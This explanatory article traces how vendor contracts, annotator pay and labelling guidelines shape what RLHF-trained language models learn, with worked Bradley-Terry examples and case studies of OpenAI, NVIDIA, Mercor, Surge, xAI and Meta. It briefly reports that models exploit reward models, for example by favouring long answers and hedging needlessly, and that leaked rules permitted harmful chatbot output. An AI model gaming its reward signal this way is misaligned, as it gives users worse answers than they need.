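# How vendor contracts and annotation pipelines shape the values AI models learn from human feedback

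## How does an annotator's choice become a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which leaves it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore put the model through post-training, a series of further stages that teach it to answer questions and to do so in a particular manner. RLHF is the stage that uses people's opinions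 about that manner.

Annotators supply those opinions: people who compare, score, write or correct model answers for pay. A developer can recruit its own, but the usual route is a contract with a vendor, a firm that finds and manages annotators and sells their judgments. The two sides then agree on written instructions and a delivery schedule. All of this can affect which answer wins, and so what the finished model comes to value. "Value" has a modest meaning here. It is what a model tends to favour when several answers would do, such as sympathy over briskness or caution over compliance. (The pretraining text and the developer's own written principles shape those tendencies too.)

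### One comparison

Lambert's book gives an example of two answers to the same user, neither of which is wrong. The user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and gives the user permission to rest. Answer B tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it.

An annotator reads two answers and picks the better one. This choice, called a preference comparison, is the basic unit of RLHF data. Developers like this method because people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. But the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be bad.

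Few developers publish what the annotation task looks like in practice, but NVIDIA did for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. The vendors Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each annotator chose from seven options. Six ranged from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and the seventh rejected both responses. The annotator then justified the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators could search the web but were not allowed to use language models.

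Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA then combined their verdicts into one. Suppose five people see the presentation answers. Two call A better, one calls it slightly better, one calls B slightly better and one calls B better. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three verdicts that are closest together, which here are the three for A, then averages them and rounds the result to "A is better". The two people who preferred the blunt answer do not affect the overall score. If even the three closest verdicts had been more than two points apart, NVIDIA would have discarded the pair, on the assumption that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

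The pair now joins a pool of tens of thousands of others. In the standard training formula, each entry consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and doesn't identify the annotator. The strength of the preference is usually dropped at this point too, according to Lambert.

### From choices to scores

The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is normally a language model itself, with a small extra component that outputs a single number in place of text. Nobody tells it what the right score for an answer is. It has only the choices, and the link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

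$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probability unchanged, because it depends only on the difference.

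Turned round, the formula converts a split in opinion into a gap in score. If 70 per cent of people prefer the sympathetic answer, then

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

A 60/40 split gives a gap of about 0.41, and a 90/10 split about 2.2.

Training finds such gaps by trial and correction. For every pair, the reward model incurs a penalty of $-\ln P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$, which is small when it already scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scored the chosen answer well below. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, the average penalty is lowest at a gap of about 0.85. If someone first reduces the hundred labels to one majority verdict, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it. The rest of the data and the common practice of going through the dataset only once then limit how wide the gap becomes.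 The apparently clerical decision about how to combine votes therefore also affects how strongly training pushes the reward model to prefer sympathy.

The reward model also has to generalise, because almost every answer it later scores is new to it. If annotators across thousands of pairs pick the answer that opens by acknowledging feelings, the model will give higher scores to whatever tends to accompany such openings. That might be sympathy, or it might equally be length if the sympathetic answers happened to be longer. The labels alone can't separate the two, and a bias towards long answers is among the best-known side effects of RLHF.

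### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the language model writes several answers to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a constraint, this process would push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. They maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times that drift, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the language model closer to its starting point.

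OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others copied, on annotators' comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. It then trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers in place of annotators.

At the exact optimum, this stage of training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either presentation answer, and the score gap is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70/30 split among annotators. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the sympathetic answer 70 per cent of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that answer rise to roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training runs don't reach the optimum, so this figure is idealised, but a majority preference among annotators can still become something the model does nearly always.

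Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, achieves the same result from the same pairs without a separate reward model. It scores answers using the language model's own probabilities. An answer's implied score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the starting model, and training applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to these scores. Customers can buy this as a service. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* specifies a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and the tuning makes the first kind of response likelier and the second rarer. For tracing values, RLHF and DPO hardly differ, because whatever happened to a label before training affects the model either way.

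### What the formula takes for granted

All of this rests on an assumption about where labels come from, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. For every prompt and pair of answers, some share of the whole population prefers answer A, and each label is a random draw from that population. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, any given label has a 0.7 probability of favouring A. The paper remarks that the field has relied on this assumption "(unconsciously)", and it is indeed seldom stated.

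The mildest way for it to fail is carelessness. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who attends to some items and flips a coin on the rest. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, a true 70/30 split shows up as 66/34 and the score gap falls from 0.85 to about 0.66. That weakens the lesson without reversing it, and more data will sharpen the estimate of the weakened gap. Pressures that act on all annotators in the same direction do more harm. If everyone is in a hurry and the longer answer looks more thorough, the split itself moves, and more data from the same source only makes the reward model surer of the wrong number. (Some labels may not express a preference of any kind, which is a deeper problem.)

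It isn't even obvious that developers want a faithful draw from the population. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that they sometimes want annotators to apply the developer's own standards to new cases, in which event a popular but off-policy answer counts as an error. Coyne sorts the design choices into selection, instructions, validation and aggregation, and finds that technical reports often leave the reasons for them partly or wholly unstated. Adding working time and tools, a pipeline can alter labels at these points:

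- Who does the work. NVIDIA's project required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.
- What the instructions ask for. NVIDIA had its code annotators consider whether a program carried enough comments, and a reward model trained on their choices has reason to favour commented code.
- How long annotators get. Someone with half an hour can run the program or look up the claim. Someone with three minutes has to go by appearances.
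- Which tools they use. An annotator who asks a chatbot to choose hands in the chatbot's preference under a human name.
- Which labels the vendor or developer keeps, as with the two lost votes for the blunt answer.

The NVIDIA data offer weak evidence that the choice of vendor matters as well. Scale AI's annotators, who covered general, science and code questions, mostly gave firm verdicts, and their scores peak at "better" in both directions. Translated's annotators, who covered languages other than English, gave weaker preferences, and their combined scores cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the competing answers were closer in quality. But the code prompts came from the same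 collection, and Scale AI's annotators still judged those firmly. This slightly favours the vendor explanation, although code that fails to run would tend to get a firm verdict from any annotator. NVIDIA would have had to give both vendors the same items to tell which explanation is right.

### Where human judgments enter training in 2026

The largest companies still use comparisons by paid workers. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) as jobs for workers from outside data platforms. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists human-preference data as part of the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The public does not know how much of the preference data behind current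 models comes from people rather than AI.

Cost gives developers a reason to use AI judgments instead of human ones. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and training then proceeds as it would with human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This seems to understate the bias in human data from a pipeline, because annotators who share instructions and a deadline will also share some errors, which bias the data.

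AI judges still often depend on human labels. Wang and colleagues used their comparisons to train generative reward models, which are language models that judge by writing out an assessment. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation, has a model draft five candidate rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, for each labelled pair of images. It then discards any rubric that contradicts the original preference. In such a system, a vendor's labels may determine what the AI judge rewards even if they never train a reward model directly.

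Rubrics have become a major form of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five mysterious artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric's hard rules include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and style. A language model can write such a rubric, but developers also use professionals for specialised work. However, a professional's rubric may not capture the professional's judgment. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 legal tasks with rubrics that legal experts had written, and generated answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared the answers with each other and also scored them against the rubrics. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1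 is a perfect match. The correlation for the rubric scores was 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long.

That gap is surprising, but the researchers created the quality differences themselves by varying the prompt, and the rubrics may have rewarded qualities the prompts didn't vary. The study also tested only evaluation, not training. Yang and colleagues cite other work in which models trained on rubric rewards followed instructions better than models trained against preference-based reward models.

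Some training needs no human judge, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has taken a growing share of training effort since late 2024. People still choose or write many of the problems, and the checkable tasks don't teach a model how to speak to someone who is panicking about a presentation. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that made this kind of training famous, went through a final round that mixed reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

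## Who contracts with whom, and what do the contracts pay for?

The annotator who compares the two presentation answers usually has no contract with the developer whose model will learn from the choice. The developer contracts with a vendor, which may employ annotators itself, hire them through staffing firms, or sign them up on an online platform as independent contractors. Each contract has its own terms for pay, rejected work, secrecy and cancellation.

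Most of these contracts are secret. The public record consists mainly of one developer's standard terms, one vendor's documents for its workers, and the terms that a journalist reported from a few 2021 contracts. Nearly everything else comes from workers' accounts and the companies' replies to them.

### What the developer buys

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is a template for vendors of all kinds, with a clause for those that provide crowd work. The vendor may invoice only for work that Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic may inspect the work first. If Anthropic disputes part of an invoice, it doesn't owe that part until the two sides settle the dispute. Anthropic can end the agreement at any time by written notice, normally with immediate effect, though the vendor may then charge a proportionate price for unfinished work.

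The vendor staffs, instructs and manages the annotators and sets their pay. The agreement specifies that the rates Anthropic pays "are not wage rates". The vendor needs written consent to subcontract, and it must cover Anthropic's costs if a worker claims to be Anthropic's employee. The developer therefore controls the product but leaves control of the workers to the vendor. That is normal when buying software or catering, but odd for preference comparisons, where the product is the workers' judgment.

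The template contains no prices, quantities or quality thresholds. The two sides set those in a separate statement of work for each project. That statement can also override the general terms if it expressly says so. The template therefore shows Anthropic's standard position, but not how Anthropic bought any particular batch of comparisons or whether it paid per hour or per item.

The most recent deal for which both the vendor's fee and the workers' pay are known dates from 2021, and it involved labelling toxic text rather than comparing chatbot answers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, between OpenAI and the vendor Sama. Around three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which OpenAI used to build a detector for toxic text. OpenAI paid Sama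 $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, depending on seniority and on how well they met targets for accuracy and speed. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay.

The workers and Sama also disagreed about the pace. Workers reported 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama reported 70. At $12.50 an hour, a shift cost OpenAI $112.50 per worker, or 45 to 75 cents per label by the workers' figures and about $1.60 by Sama's. When a developer pays a fixed hourly rate, whoever sets the pace also determines the price per label.

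### How the annotator gets paid

Google buys ratings of its AI products from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters (Google's word for annotators) directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

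About 1,800 raters work under this arrangement, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, which the raters addressed to both companies and which includes results from their own survey. Generalist raters who had not been promoted earned between $16.00 and $19.57 an hour. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate according to The Nation, earned between $20 and $30 for the same role. Some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32, so pay for newer recruits seems to have fallen. Seventy per cent of promoted raters got no raise, and according to the letter, colleagues were turning down posts as reviewers and team leads for this reason. If so, the job of checking other raters' judgments goes to those willing to do it without extra pay.

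AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic uses so many staffing firms to make them bid against each other. In their letter, the raters complain that all the firms pay much the same wages, and they raise the possibility of collusion. Neither document cites a contract, and wages could also be similar because GlobalLogic pays every firm the same rate. How much of that payment the firms keep is unknown.

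In February 2025 the union alleged in a federal complaint that GlobalLogic had restricted discussion of pay on its internal forums and fired a worker who started such discussions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reported Google's response that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. Google also said that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment.

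Google used to intervene more in vendors' pay and benefits. In 2019 it announced that vendors would have to pay at least $15 an hour plus health benefits, but it later reversed that decision, as a rater wrote in Fortune (2024). Setting wages is a form of control, and a developer with enough control over a vendor's workers could legally count as their employer. US labour officials have ruled that Alphabet was the employer of other contract staff on these grounds, which Alphabet is contesting in court. Developers may therefore avoid deciding the pay and conditions of the people whose judgment they depend on, although no public document gives this legal risk as Google's motive.

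Platform vendors do without employment altogether. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor engages all of them as independent contractors on standard agreements. Mercor's *Contracts* sets out two ways of paying them:

- Under an hourly contract, the usual kind, software called Insightful records the annotator's working time. Mercor pays for that time whatever the quality of the work, though poor work can cost the annotator future projects. It may also deduct hours if, for example, screenshots show no activity or the annotator used AI tools where the project forbids them. The annotator can dispute a deduction.
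- Under a deliverable-based contract, typical of projects that involve rubrics, the annotator earns a fixed sum once all the assigned items have been submitted and approved. Someone with nine approved items out of ten gets nothing. The contract can become void without further notice if the customer changes its plans.

An annotator on the first kind of contract can spend an extra ten minutes thinking without losing pay, at least in the short term. On the second kind, the extra time is unpaid and a single rejection is expensive, so it makes sense to write whatever the reviewer is likely to approve.

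The vendor's incentive depends on its contracts with both the developer and the annotators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays $10 for each accepted comparison and the vendor pays annotators $20 an hour. A comparison that takes 20 minutes costs the vendor $6.67 in wages, and one that takes ten minutes costs $3.33. Halving the time saves $3.33 per item, so the vendor earns more unless the acceptance rate falls by more than 33 percentage points. The risk of losing future business would make the vendor more careful than this calculation implies. But both the acceptance rate and future business depend on whether the developer can recognise hasty judgments when it inspects the work, and preference comparisons have no answer key to check them against.

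On some projects, pay depends on the outcome of the task. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour tasks in which annotators had to make a model fail and earned nothing if they did not succeed before time ran out. This is one person's account, but such a rule gives an annotator with five minutes left a strong reason to call a borderline answer a failure. A developer that trains on those labels would teach its model to avoid acceptable answers.

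The same report includes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Just under a third had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. More than half said they were not paid for qualification tests. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. Several interviewees also described rejections without a reason. This is a problem for the data as well as the workers, because an annotator who doesn't know what was wrong with a judgment has to guess what the vendor wants next time.

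### Cancellations and pay cuts

In November 2025 Mercor emailed thousands of contractors that Musen, a large project for Meta, was over, citing "project scope changes". Several contractors had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that Musen had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, according to two people who had worked on it. The work included comparing models and ranking which did better.

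Soon afterwards, contractors received an offer to join a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, down from $21 on Musen. One person who switched said the tasks were the same. Mercor's email presented the lower rate as a trade-off for steadier work and higher caps on weekly hours. A contractor would have to work 52.5 hours on Nova to earn the $840 that 40 hours on Musen paid. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong, and added that the company is open about the work being temporary. Meta declined to comment.

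These rates were low for Mercor. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had said in September that its contractors averaged $95 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 or more for specialists across the industry. Someone who knows only that a label came from Mercor therefore knows very little about who made it or on what terms.

The company's spending on contractors has grown quickly while their number has stayed about the same. In October 2025 it reported more than 30,000 contractors and payments of over $1.5 million a day. By August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Average daily pay per person therefore rose from about $50 to about $133. If the average rate was still $95 an hour, $133 covers less than an hour and a half of work a day, so many of these people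 must be working part-time or intermittently.

Workers' accounts from 2026 fit that picture. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge, which appeared in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One, a writer with the pseudonym Katya, was two days into her first Mercor project when it stopped, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find prompts the model failed on, in the same time as before. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects where the demands rose while the time and pay shrank.

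The screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. In an article excerpted by Longreads, she describes how the chat channel and the documents would vanish in the middle of a task without any message. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

Vendors can also end contracts early. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories on a separate project, which OpenAI attributed to a miscommunication.

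A pay cut changes who stays, because annotators with better options can leave. The contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that people had wanted to boycott the project but couldn't afford to. A developer that pools labels from before and after such a cut may therefore be combining the preferences of two rather different groups. Repeated cancellations also mean that annotators keep starting again on unfamiliar guidelines. Both effects are inferences. Testing the first would require giving the same comparisons to annotators on both projects, and neither Mercor nor Meta has reported doing that.

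### What annotators don't know

Anthropic's template forbids a vendor to identify Anthropic as a customer. At Mercor, Dzieza found, managers spoke only of "the client" and gave every project a code name. Workers who discovered the client's identity were not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement let them say little more than that they were supplying expertise in some field to a leading AI lab. Some were so worried about breaching it that they replaced even the code names when they talked online, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

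This secrecy matters most when the right answer depends on what the product is for. On her second project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. Among other things, she had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Suppose a user writes "Yesterday I go to market" and carries on with the story. A language tutor should probably correct the verb, but a general assistant that did so instead of responding to the story might seem rude.

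When annotators have to guess a product's purpose, their conflicting guesses can nearly cancel out a strong preference. In a hypothetical example, half the annotators think the product is a tutor and prefer the correction 90 per cent of the time, while the other half think it is a general assistant and prefer the correction 20 per cent of the time. The correction then wins 55 per cent of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula, close to indifference. If the annotators had known the purpose, the gap would have been 2.2 in favour of the correction for a tutor, or 1.4 against it for an assistant.

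Developers have reasons for secrecy. A project can reveal an unreleased product, and annotators who know which answer came from the client's model might favour it. But neither reason requires hiding what the product is for. Guidelines can describe the intended users without naming the company, and annotators can know a chatbot's purpose without knowing which model wrote which answer. Some projects also don't hide the client. GlobalLogic's raters know that they work on Google's products, and the vendor Turing has advertised for raters for "Gemini Personalization Evals".

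Clients may learn more about annotators than annotators learn about them. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits in 2026 after a data breach. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. If they are right, some clients could see what annotators did on their computers, while the annotators didn't know the clients' names. Mercor told Dzieza that its monitoring software is necessary to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI.

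### What developers require of vendors

Some developers set standards for the vendors they use. Anthropic says in its system cards that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices. Its template contract requires crowd-work vendors to meet the minimum expectations in its wellbeing standards and to "consider" the best practices. The contract also rules out third-party beneficiaries unless it expressly names them, so annotators seem unable to enforce those standards themselves.

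Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* reports that Google DeepMind prohibits rejecting large numbers of tasks at once without a reason, and always pays workers for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. An annotator with that guarantee can choose an unpopular label without risking the day's pay. The policy covers research teams that buy data, but it isn't clear whether it also protects the people who rate Gemini through GlobalLogic.

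Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of AI companies and other organisations, also publishes questions for developers to ask a vendor before signing a contract. One is how many workers quit in the past year and how many the vendor dismissed. Another is how workers can raise a complaint. The first answer would also help a developer understand its data, since high turnover means that the people labelling it keep changing.

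Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on what they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic no points for naming its main sources of human data, publishing the instructions it gives them, or disclosing its labour practices, although it acknowledged significant information about worker protections. Anthropic answered that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. Across the industry, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Some of that drop may reflect new questions about data acquisition and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The centre's example of a satisfactory answer on labour practices takes only two sentences to give the annotators'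 location, their pay and their protections when handling toxic material.

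## Do the labels record the annotators' values or the client's?

Annotators work from written guidelines that define a better answer for a particular project. When the guidelines settle a comparison and the annotator follows them, the label records the values of whoever wrote them, which could be the client or the vendor. The label records the annotator's own values when the guidelines don't settle the comparison. Labels look the same in every case, so judging how much each party's values contribute requires reading the guidelines, which few companies publish. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published guidelines for individual projects, and journalists have obtained several others.

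### Guidelines that companies published

OpenAI's instructions to annotators for InstructGPT are old but unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI defined each word with examples. A helpful answer doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" rejects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

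The three criteria often conflict. OpenAI ranked helpfulness first for the training data, but ranked truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation of the models. Suppose a user wants an advert for a vitamin pill, and one answer is lively but exaggerates the health benefits while the other is accurate but dull. An annotator following the training order would probably choose the lively one, and the same annotator would choose the accurate one in the final evaluation. The choice would change because OpenAI's ranking did, even though the annotator's values stayed the same.

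Annotators made some decisions themselves. In the final evaluation, a much more helpful answer could be rated higher even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the stakes were low. Annotators had to decide what "slightly" meant. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAI picked annotators whose judgment resembled its researchers' own. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared the results with its researchers' labels, using a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement. Researchers also answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides the annotators' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences". They also suspected that the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions because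 they had told annotators to reward humility about what can be known.

NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are longer and more prescriptive. Before ranking a pair of responses, annotators rated each one on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Overall helpfulness was supposed to count most in the ranking, followed by correctness and then clarity. NVIDIA told annotators to generally prefer responses made easier to read by paragraphs, lists or tables, and to choose "much better" if the difference in readability and formatting was major. If two responses seemed tied, annotators were supposed to rate the shorter one slightly better.

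Rules like these can produce a preference that the annotators don't have. Suppose they are evenly split on whether they like lists. If half of them apply the formatting rule and the other half follow their own taste, the response with the list wins 75 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives a score gap of 1.1, while a genuine 70/30 preference gives only 0.85.

NVIDIA also left a good deal to the annotators' own judgment. The scale for overall helpfulness covers "any other relevant quality consideration", and annotators could use "slightly better" when their choice was a matter of personal preference. No rule weighs sympathy against briskness, so someone comparing the two answers to the panicking presenter would have to go by their own standards. The written justification would have to hide this, because NVIDIA banned phrases such as "I think that" and prescribed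 how justifications should begin, for example "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". As a result, a statement of taste reads just like the correction of a factual mistake.

The annotators' justifications hint that they absorbed the guidelines. In a keyword search, Wang and colleagues found words about length or detail in 38 per cent of the justifications for code and 31 per cent of those for general prompts. They attribute the difference to the instruction about code comments. However, the code responses were also about a fifth longer, which could have prompted the same remarks.

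Annotators had to skip some prompts whatever the user's intention, including unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. NVIDIA's examples include a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal, and a request for an imaginary dialogue between a self-harming patient and a psychologist. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have to score answers to a desperate user by extrapolating from milder cases, such as the nervous presenter. Neither NVIDIA nor its annotators would have decided what a good answer to that user looks like.

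### Guidelines that leaked

In July 2025 a reporter found an 83-page document by the vendor Surge AI on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes rules on medicine, sex, violence and hate speech, many of which Surge explained through pairs of similar prompts:

- A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but can explain in general terms how people break into office buildings.
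- It should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but can tell an inoffensive joke about gay people.
- It can't give instructions for making a 3D gun, but can describe how manufacturers make guns.

The rules always forbade medical advice. They did not class claims about AI taking over the world as dangerous content, and annotators had to mark such claims "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this showed a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. That may read too much into the rule. The dangerous content category seems to have been meant for material that helps people hurt others, and a prediction that AI will take over doesn't do that.

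Annotators still had to decide whether a new prompt was more like the forbidden example or the permitted one, and whether a joke was insulting. Surge had recently relaxed its rules, and it warned annotators who marked answers as unsafe but personally thought them fine that they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge was treating an annotator's personal opinion as evidence of what the rules meant, but the warning applied only when that opinion was more permissive than the annotator's reading of them.

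Surge removed the document after Inc. asked about it. A spokesperson said it was several years old and purely for internal research, and called the examples intentionally provocative. Surge had last updated it in July 2024, a year before the removal. Google and OpenAI are among Surge's clients, but no evidence links these rules to a particular client's model.

A second leak from Surge the same month did involve a named client. Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* described a spreadsheet of websites that annotators on an Anthropic project could and could not use. The permitted sites included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, while the forbidden ones included The New York Times and Reddit. Other project documents covered making Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoiding "offensive" statements and citing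 documents more accurately.

An annotator working from such a list can decide what a source means but not which sources count. If the only support for a claim is a report in The New York Times, an annotator who follows the list can't cite it. The reason for the bans isn't public. Copyright may explain the bans in part, but not fully, since many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic letting it train on their data.

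Anthropic replied that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement", that it had not known of the list until that day, and that it could not validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on who made the list, but said that it takes data security seriously and was looking into the matter. If Anthropic's account is right, annotators who worked on its model were following editorial rules that Anthropic had neither written nor seen. This can happen when a contract leaves instruction and management to the vendor.

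xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hires annotators directly and calls them tutors, so there is no vendor to share responsibility for its instructions. According to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, new tutors had to review a document on the company's "principles" and on how to spot bias. xAI listed topics that its chatbot Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. These included what the company called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, and "activism" centred on politics and climate. The Pratt Perspective, in *Grok AI*, summarises the same report and adds a prescribed answer: asked about racism against white people, Grok should reply with "a hard yes". This is a second-hand summary, but if it is accurate, nothing is left to the tutor on that question.

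On most questions, tutors had to use their own judgment to recognise bias, but someone who has just read a list of suspect topics will look for bias there first. Four workers told Business Insider that the training methods seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one thought that xAI's process for training tutors was designed to filter out people on the left. Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher, saw the approach as a way to set Grok apart from other chatbots. xAI did not respond to requests for comment. The instructions would be easier to defend as a correction for tutors' own political views if the list of topics also included causes popular on the right.

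Meta's rules are a stark example of a client's standards replacing an annotator's. In August 2025, Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages that defines which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable in training. According to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information. A contractor who found such a chat repugnant would still have had to mark it as acceptable. Willison regrets that such documents are secret, because he considers them among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave.

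### What the annotator is there to do

Whether a developer should override its annotators depends on why it hired them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide. In *evidence*, they tell the developer facts or community opinions that it doesn't know. In *authority*, they have a right to decide, because they represent the wider population and the developer has agreed to accept their decision.

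| Role | Typical question | Suitable annotators | How to treat dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the developer would | As an error; overrule it, and drop annotators who diverge too much |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant expertise | As a sign that somebody is wrong; a majority verdict may be enough |
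| Evidence about opinions | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the finding; keep the percentages |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random, representative group | As a legitimate vote; majority rule may settle it, possibly with extra weight for minorities |

Suppose again that 70 annotators choose the sympathetic answer to the presenter and 30 choose the brisk one. If the annotators are meant to apply the judgment of a developer that favours sympathy, the 30 have made a mistake, and the developer loses nothing by deleting their labels. If their choices are evidence of what users like, the split is the result, and deleting the 30 labels would falsify it. If the annotators have authority, the 30 were entitled to take part in the decision but were outvoted.

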